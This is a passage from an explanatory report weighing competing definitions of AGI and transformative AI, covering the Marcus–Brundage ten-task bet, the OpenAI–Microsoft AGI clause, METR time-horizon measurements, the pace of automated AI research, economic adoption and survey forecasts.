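Marcus had answered the 2023 essay with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that good results do not reveal how a system gets them. In a classic experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people, and the birds could then do the same with new photographs, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models rated the reliability of news sources much as human judges did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people often held back, while the models still gave confident ratings.

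The news study supports a weaker conclusion than the one Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw from it. The models' overconfidence was visible in their answers, so a better test of behavior could detect it without anyone looking inside the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, does not depend on how an agent gets its results. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a better argument when they list what systems could not yet do reliably. They found that models lacked lasting goals, struggled with long projects and depended on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

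Some of that list is now out of date. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still say that AI had solved only isolated mathematical problems, some of which were open mainly because few people had worked on them. A proof made with AI has since settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, and problems mentioned that often were not open simply because few people had worked on them.

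The complaint about long projects has held up better. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the limit fell to 70 minutes. Many employers would want a far higher success rate than that.

Two of the researchers who popularized the idea of AGI have other objections. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet, and would learn better than people do from much less reading. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he could not do, although it is faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. His first point isn't an objection under most of the definitions compared so far, since they require only human ability. His second point is more serious, but the autumn's mathematical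 results make it harder to maintain, at least for mathematics.

Walsh expects that anyone who looks will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That is very likely true, but it counts against Astra being AGI only if AGI has to match *every* human ability. Otherwise, a few such failures are only blind spots, like the doctored strawberry.

### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 Marcus agreed on a test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected much faster progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

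- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
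- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. As an ordinary bet, these odds would make sense for Brundage only if the chance of eight successes were above 91%. A panel of judges will decide. Each task may take up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

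This test is better than most because it fixes the tasks, the pass mark, the budget and the date in advance, and gives somebody the authority to decide. Its weakness is that it is too hard. Marcus and Brundage themselves rate four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as at the limit of what the best people can do. Passing requires eight successes, so it must include at least two of the hardest four, which almost nobody could manage. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make "well-educated adult" concrete, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

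The order in which AI is completing the tasks is also unexpected. The mathematical task is one of the hardest four, and AGI Society credits Astra with completing it. The recent proofs may also persuade the judges that AI has made a discovery of Nobel caliber, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. AI could then pass without writing a great book or screenplay, provided it also did the six easier tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four of the ten by the end of 2025.

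### One set of results, many verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper found that only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological testing or on learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones were undecided because nobody had shown that AI was replacing labor. With models and results up to December 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, the verdicts are roughly these:

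| Definition | Has AI met it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, by 2023 | Models attempt almost any question |
| General intelligence by reasonable standards (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, before Astra | Human-level results in many fields |
| Median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI) | Perhaps | Nobody has fixed the list of tasks or tested all of it |
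| Well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | The last official score was 57%, with zero for storing new memories |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Astra has shown this only for small games |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | Failures on most of AutomationBench |
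| Building a $1 billion company (Fridman and Huang) | No | No known example |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undecided | The judges have until after 2027 |
| Expert-level automation of nearly all non-physical work, including projects of several months (METR) | No | Poor reliability on long tasks |

The nearest evidence on whether AI meets Huang's March definition is discouraging. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on rent, approved staff leave without checking and lost $62,000 in four months.

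Judgments about Astra's memory depend on what counts as remembering. In OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search its earlier conversations. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its own network or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it adapts to the user. Searchable notes address part of Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to long inputs, because the model no longer has to reread everything. A test could settle whether the notes are good enough for work that takes weeks.

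The autumn's mathematics changes this table less than its importance might suggest. It may help AI with one of the ten tasks in the bet. It also weakens the charge that AI only recombines what it has read, and is relevant to Hassabis's wish for an AGI that invents its own hypotheses. But GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in the AGI Score, and proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make a model better at following a film or running a shop.

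### Why the argument grows as AI improves

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the approach to AGI with driving from New York to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is clear enough at the start, and for most of the drive everyone in the car agrees that they haven't arrived. They start to disagree only near the end, because one passenger meant the first suburb, another meant Oakland and a third meant the Golden Gate Bridge.

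The same is true of definitions of AGI. Suppose, for simplicity, that ability could be measured on a single scale and that ten people set the threshold for AGI at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. An AI at 5 would fail all ten definitions, so everyone would agree that it wasn't AGI. At 50 it would meet five and fail five, and disagreement would be greatest. Above 100 everyone would agree that it was AGI. In 2015 hardly anyone needed to know which definition a colleague was using, because no system met any of them.

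Huxiu argues that the dispute over Astra proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would dispute a machine that had crossed the threshold. This would follow only if there were one threshold. The dispute shows that Astra has not met every definition of AGI, which nobody denies, but people who use a less demanding definition can still correctly say that Astra has met it.

### What has depended on the word

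For several years a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Huxiu traces the history of a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft could profit from everything up to AGI, but if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology. The clause was meant to protect OpenAI's original purpose, which was that AGI should benefit humanity and not belong to a single company.

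Huxiu reports that the contract did not define AGI, so neither company could settle whether it had arrived. OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it. In 2023 they reportedly added a second trigger, AI that could generate about $100 billion in profits. This was much easier to check, but it had little to do with intelligence. Google's parent company made about that much in 2024, mostly from search and advertising.

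The terms changed again when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 and Microsoft received about 27% of the company. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. The panel removed the conflict of interest, but experts who disagreed about what AGI means could still reach different verdicts on the same model. In February 2026 the companies said that their definition and procedure had not changed. Two months later they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Microsoft's license now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

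By September, Brockman could speak of an AGI era without affecting the contract. When a reporter asked whether this was an official declaration, he answered that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea. Huxiu does not infer a motive from this sequence of events, and there may be none. But the term no longer determines who owns the technology, so companies can use it more freely.

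Financial markets barely reacted to the claim. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor test because so many things affect them, and that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better one. Each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to raise growth by eight points, real rates should rise by about eight. They have risen by three or four since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to spending on data centers. Two economists at MIT, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term government bond yields tend to fall slightly around major model releases, as if investors had hoped for more. This is evidence about what investors expect AI to do to the economy. A machine could match a well-educated adult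 in every domain and still be too expensive, or too hard to fit into existing companies, to raise growth by eight points.

Under the executive order of September 29, 2026, the US government calls all AI "Super Intelligence", a name that has even less to do with ability. The law firm Arnold & Porter confirmed in November that the legal definition of AI is unchanged. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. A program that only flags suspicious tax returns is therefore "super intelligence" in an official memo. The name will not change companies' legal duties, but readers of federal documents will have to work out whether "super intelligence" means ordinary software or a machine that exceeds all human ability.

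### Should people stop using the term?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in "AGI is not a milestone" (2025) that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects on society. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. Nobody who saw the first atomic bomb explode in 1945 could doubt that it worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. A new AI model has no comparable moment, because companies and governments need years to reorganize their work around it. Reaching AGI, if it is defined by what a machine can do, therefore predicts little about what will happen next. People could define AGI by its effects instead, but then they would recognize it only afterwards. Brockman's version of the claim fits this second description, since he was guessing which model people would pick out when they looked back in a couple of years.

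The speed of change in mathematics is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Within a year, AI went from isolated successes to solving dozens of famous problems, without a long period of adoption. But mathematics is an unusually easy case, because a proof needs no factory, customers or regulatory approval, and a computer can often check it. The example also supports part of their argument, since the change came from one specific ability and did not depend on whether the models were AGI.

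In another 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the field should stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal", the single aim by which researchers judge their progress. They think the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, so that people who want quite different things appear to be working on the same project, and that it lets researchers avoid saying what their systems are for. They recommend more specific goals, a wider variety of them, and more people involved in choosing them. A defender of AGI could answer that pursuing generality has worked, since one model now handles law, programming and mathematics, which separate projects might never have achieved. This shows that generality is useful, but not that researchers need to agree on how much of it a system must have to count as AGI.

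*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a reason to think the argument over the term AGI will never end. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, including art and democracy, "essentially contested". Calling a country democratic both describes and praises it, so people who agree on every fact about its elections may still disagree about the label. The word "intelligence" also both describes and praises. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rival sides agree on an example. It predicts only that better AI will not be enough to end the dispute.

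So far the prediction has been right about the word, but evidence has still settled some questions. Hardly anyone disputed that Astra had learned the ARC games, and ARC Prize gave up its expectation that people would stay more efficient. People change their minds when they have agreed on a test, but they still disagree about whether the test measures AGI. In practice, people often solve this by naming the ability and leaving out the label, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks.

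That isn't always necessary, because a vague term can be good enough for planning. The driver from New York can choose a highway and buy fuel without deciding between Oakland and San Francisco. If a government expects AI to meet the various definitions at different times between 2026 and 2036, and a system for retraining workers would take ten years to build, it should start now whichever definition is right. If the system took only one year to build and was expensive to maintain, the government would need to know which abilities made it necessary, and "AGI" would be too vague to help. The word is also too vague for a contract or a law, where somebody has to decide on a particular day whether the condition has been met. Microsoft and OpenAI tried a profit threshold and an expert panel before settling, after seven years, on two dates.

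## What capabilities would make AI transformative?

Some forecasters avoid arguing about the word AGI by defining advanced AI by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition requires no list of cognitive tasks and no group of people to compare the machine with. It is also closer to what a funder or a government wants to know. An AI that could only design better batteries and crops might change the world more than one that could hold a conversation about anything.

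A revolution is easiest to recognize once it is over, so Karnofsky added tests that people could apply sooner. AI would pass one of them if, for about what it costs to employ people, it could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. Fixing the year avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter, under which an AI can stop being AGI because it has made office work cheap. Another test covers surveillance systems and autonomous weapons, which could transform a society without doing most people's jobs.

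Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022) that people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three grades, all of which require a change that is practically irreversible:

| Grade | How far the change reaches | A change of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | one area of society, such as warfare or education | nuclear weapons, in warfare |
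| Transformative | most important aspects of life | electricity |
| Radically transformative | most aspects of life, and far enough to shift the usual measures of human progress and well-being | the industrial revolution |

Karnofsky's definition belongs in the bottom row. People who expect AI to matter as much as electricity and people who expect a new industrial revolution may both call it transformative, although they disagree about nearly all of its consequences. The lowest grade is much easier to reach, and this autumn's proofs make research mathematics a plausible example.

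### A tenfold rise in growth

Economic growth puts a number on the highest grade. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, forecasters often take transformative AI to mean AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. (Language models drafted most of the report, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.)

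An economy that grows at a steady rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, roughly the world's recent rate, that is about 23 years. At 30%, it is a little over two and a half. After a decade, an economy growing at 3% a year is a third larger, and one growing at 30% is almost fourteen times as large. Growth rates have risen tenfold before, but the rise took more than a hundred years. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, and by about 3% a year in the last quarter of the 20th century.

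Annual growth of 30% is much harder to reach than a large one-time gain. Suppose AI made everybody twice as productive over ten years and then stopped improving. Growth would rise from 3% to about 10% for the decade, then fall back to 3%. People would be twice as rich as they would otherwise have been, but growth would never have come near 30%. To sustain that rate, the economy would have to double about every two and a half years. This is why most of the capabilities that forecasters consider sufficient involve a feedback loop, in which what AI produces helps to make more or better AI.

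Definitions based on growth also differ in whether they count actual or possible growth. For a 2020 forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra counted software as transformative if it would raise growth tenfold once people used it everywhere that was profitable. If every government banned such a system as soon as it was finished, it would still be transformative in Cotra's sense but not in Karnofsky's original one. An AI that let one country disarm all the others would not meet either version of the growth threshold unless disarming them also made the world richer.

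### Capabilities that might be enough

Automating AI research is the most direct feedback loop. To show where it would start, Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computing available, adjusted for how efficiently programs use it. Every year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

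Automated researchers would mainly improve the algorithms. If they doubled the pace of that work, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold instead of 11-fold. The extra compute could run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which would improve the algorithms even faster.

How much this speeds up AI depends on how ability grows with effective compute. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, AI then gains about one step a year. If it grows 34-fold, AI gains one and a half, so doubling the pace of algorithmic research makes AI improve only about 50% faster. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same change triples the yearly gain. Genewein and colleagues don't think anyone can say which is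 closer to the truth. They also expect the loop to slow down eventually, partly because experiments take time and chips.

A system could automate AI research without being general. It would need to excel at programming, mathematics and choosing experiments, but it could be useless at drafting a contract or calming a frightened patient. By itself, such a system would transform only AI laboratories. Forecasters treat it as sufficient for transformative AI because its successors might be able to do other kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that fully builds its own successors as a major development in the history of technology that might make people more likely to lose control.

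Karnofsky's own candidate is wider. In 2021 he described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is AI that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. The argument for it is that PASTA would restore a loop that slowly sped up growth for most of history, in which more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more food, and more food meant more people. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. With PASTA, wealth would buy chips, the chips would run AI researchers, and their discoveries would create more wealth, without a twenty-year wait for each new researcher to grow up. Karnofsky stressed that this does not require AGI. A collection of specialist programs, such as one for chemistry and another for designing engines, would be enough if together they covered the work.

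A third proposal is AI that can replace remote workers. An employer would give it an account, a mailbox and instructions, just as they would a new colleague in another city. Its effect would come from increasing the supply of labor, so it would not have to discover anything. A company that needed a thousand more accountants could rent them in an afternoon, and the profits could pay for more chips to run more AI workers.

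The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman calculated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that replaced all those workers would still narrowly fail Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages, even in the United States, and the share of such jobs is lower in poorer countries. It might well pass his original definition, though, because some of those workers do AI research. Replacing all remote workers would require a more general AI than the other proposals do, but only for work done through a screen.

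Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, finds the term "AGI" imprecise, so he wrote about "powerful AI" instead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The company that trained it can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

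Amodei's definition depends heavily on the number of copies and their speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work in a year as ten million people. UNESCO counted about nine million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, so even the low end of Amodei's range would more than double the research workforce, and with much better researchers. If its owners could afford only a hundred copies, the same system would be just as intelligent but would not meet the definition. An AI could therefore become "powerful" in Amodei's sense because chips got cheaper, without any change in what it can do.

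### From a working system to a changed society

All of these are capabilities of a system, while Karnofsky's original definition concerns effects on society. Sarma and colleagues separate capabilities from effects using three stages. In the first, a capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that developed it. In the second, people build it into products and routine work. In the third, it begins to measurably change productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power.

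Electricity shows how far apart the stages can be. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached half only around 1920. The large jump in factory productivity came during the 1920s, about forty years after the power stations opened.

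The delay came mainly from waiting until old factories were worth tearing down, rather than from ignorance of the technology. Steam-powered factories ran every machine from one engine through a system of shafts and belts. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and tall buildings. The large gains came only when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a single-story building.

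Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. Different parts of a government also need to watch different stages. Security officials need to watch the first, because a system that can break into power grids is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if only one company has it. Officials who plan retraining can wait for signs of the third, if retraining takes less time than the change does.

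### How much AI research machines already do

The stages are closest together in AI research, because an AI company can use a new system the day it finishes it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) without any help, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

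Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would finish both unaided about 20% of the time.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which are not a fair sample of all AI research. Researchers probably keep the tasks they expect agents to do badly, in which case 46% overstates the share of all AI research that agents could do. They probably also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the rise since March may understate the agents' progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour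 tasks had needed human intervention, and that people still set the research priorities.

METR, which is independent of the companies, measures something similar. Its "time horizon" is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty rather than the model's working time. When a model with an eight-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task, it usually does so much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

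By the spring METR was running out of tasks hard enough to use. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is well above the 12 hours that Huxiu gave for Astra in September. Faisal also reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

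METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times are off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon estimated at a 40-hour week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

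A week-long horizon also falls well short of the ability to do a week of somebody's job. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually check the answer. METR bases task lengths on the times of skilled people who are new to the project, so a "two-hour" task might take an experienced employee much less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths that people extrapolate from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Part of this gap may come from estimating the human times differently, but it is so large that ordinary work is evidently very different from neat tests.

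Models are weakest at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This may be because, during training, developers can automatically reward a model when a program runs or a proof checks, but have no quick way to tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion based on earlier models. It appears on a site skeptical of rapid self-improvement, but its writers recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them, and call the result tentative because the sample was small.

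If agents do so much, AI should be improving faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the increase but had no decisive evidence, and more chips or staff could have had the same effect. Outsiders can't judge for themselves because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had it removed, saying it could help competitors.

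### Little sign of it in the economy

The other thresholds look further off. Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work is largely reading, coding and writing, so it should be one of the easier employers for a remote AI worker to satisfy. No large economy is growing at close to 30% a year.

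The best studies of productivity are older than today's agents. When a company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies, the staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour. But in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on workers' own estimates of their speed.

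A Danish study comes closest to observing the gap between the second and third stages. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employer's encouragement, and users saved about 3% of their time. But by the end of 2024, any effect of chatbots on average pay or hours was smaller than 1%.

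### Is slow adoption inevitable?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's full economic effect to take decades, however capable the models become. They separate four processes: progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, people's decisions to adopt those products, and the slow reorganization of companies, professions and laws around them. Only the first can move at the speed of AI research, because the others depend on how fast people and institutions change.

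They think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but an outside study of the program in use found that it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has been through this will want a long trial before it trusts another program, even an excellent one.

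Large numbers of users do not refute the argument. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months, which Sarma and colleagues cite as a sign that AI may spread much faster than electricity did. But Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Signing up for a chatbot, like replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor, does not by itself reorganize the work.

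The strongest answer is that AI can help with its own adoption, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues also raise. Unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign a factory, an AI that could do a remote worker's job could read a company's manuals, connect its old databases, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. It would also require fewer changes than electricity did, because it could use the company's existing programs and files. Falling prices would help too. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of a given piece of AI work falls by three quarters every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

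This answer works better for some obstacles than for others. AI can do the technical work of installing itself, and new companies can organize themselves around it from the start and take customers from those that don't. But AI can't grant itself a medical license, accept legal responsibility for a mistake, or shorten a trial that needs two years of patients' results. The answer also assumes that AI has the ability whose effects are in dispute. Today's agents fail most of Epoch's ordinary office tasks when judged by the standard of an employee, so they won't be able to reorganize a hospital.

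Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow is weakest for the AI companies themselves, which need no regulator's approval to use their own models and have strong reasons to move fast. OpenAI's researchers, for example, began using agents quickly. If automated AI research is enough to bring about the other advances, slow adoption by hospitals would delay AI's effects there but would not slow the growth in what AI can do.

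### The work that is left over

Some economists would expect disappointing growth even if every company adopted AI tomorrow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well.

Suppose everything people buy takes two kinds of work in equal parts, one that AI can do and one that only people can, and that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. Economists often describe this with the harmonic mean, which is one of the averages Fourati applied to the AGI Score:

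output = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*h*)

Here *a* is the amount of work that AI can do and *h* is the amount that only people can do. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes its kind of work ten times as plentiful, output rises to about 1.8. At a thousand times, output is just under its ceiling of 2. If everyone AI displaced moved into the remaining work and doubled it, the ceiling would be 4.

As automated work became cheaper, it would account for a smaller and smaller share of spending. When *a* is ten, 91% of spending goes to the half of the work that people do, because that half has become scarce. Something similar happened to farming. American farms produce far more than they did in 1870 with a small fraction of the workers, but food became so cheap that farming is now about 1% of the economy, and further improvements to it hardly affect growth.

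The same arithmetic applies to research. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the laboratory would work twice as fast. To work ten times as fast, it would have to hand over 90% of the work, and to work a hundred times as fast, 99%. Automating the last few tasks would therefore add more speed than automating all the earlier ones. METR's results suggest that these last tasks will be the ones that need judgment, such as deciding what to test and whether the answer means anything.

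But the remaining tasks could be automated too. Genewein and colleagues note that work which still needs people would become a bottleneck, increasing the pressure to automate it. When 91% of spending goes to one kind of work, whoever finds a way to automate it will make a fortune. The growth threshold is also less demanding than it seems here. An economy growing by 30% a year takes almost nine years to reach ten times its original size. Under the same formula, automating 90% of the work would set the ceiling at ten times, which allows nearly a decade of transformative growth. AI would have to take over that 90% within the same nine years, including much of the work that people can't do from home, since jobs that can be done from home account for less than half of all wages even in the United States.

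## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

A forecaster who requires AGI to do every kind of work should expect it later than one who requires it to do only most of it. How much later is hard to find out, because surveys rarely ask about two definitions side by side. The main exception is the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025. In October 2023, the survey received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

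### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labor, which is reached when machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They received 1,714 usable answers to the HLMI question and 774 to the question about full automation.

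| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% in the 2022 survey | 50% in the 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The 69-year gap is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, they can do a surgeon's job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The question told people to think about feasibility, so Sarma and colleagues are mistaken when they explain the gap, in RAND's review of AGI forecasts, by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The gap is also not a fluke of one year, since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected full automation much later than HLMI.

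Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. People may react differently to the words "task" and "occupation", or underestimate how closely tasks and occupations are connected. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, people also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

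The assumption about science probably explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose researchers gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2116 if science continues. For their forecast to fall to 50% without that assumption, they would have to expect a one-in-three chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent HLMI. The warm-up questions are a more plausible cause, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will have it in mind when asked about all jobs.

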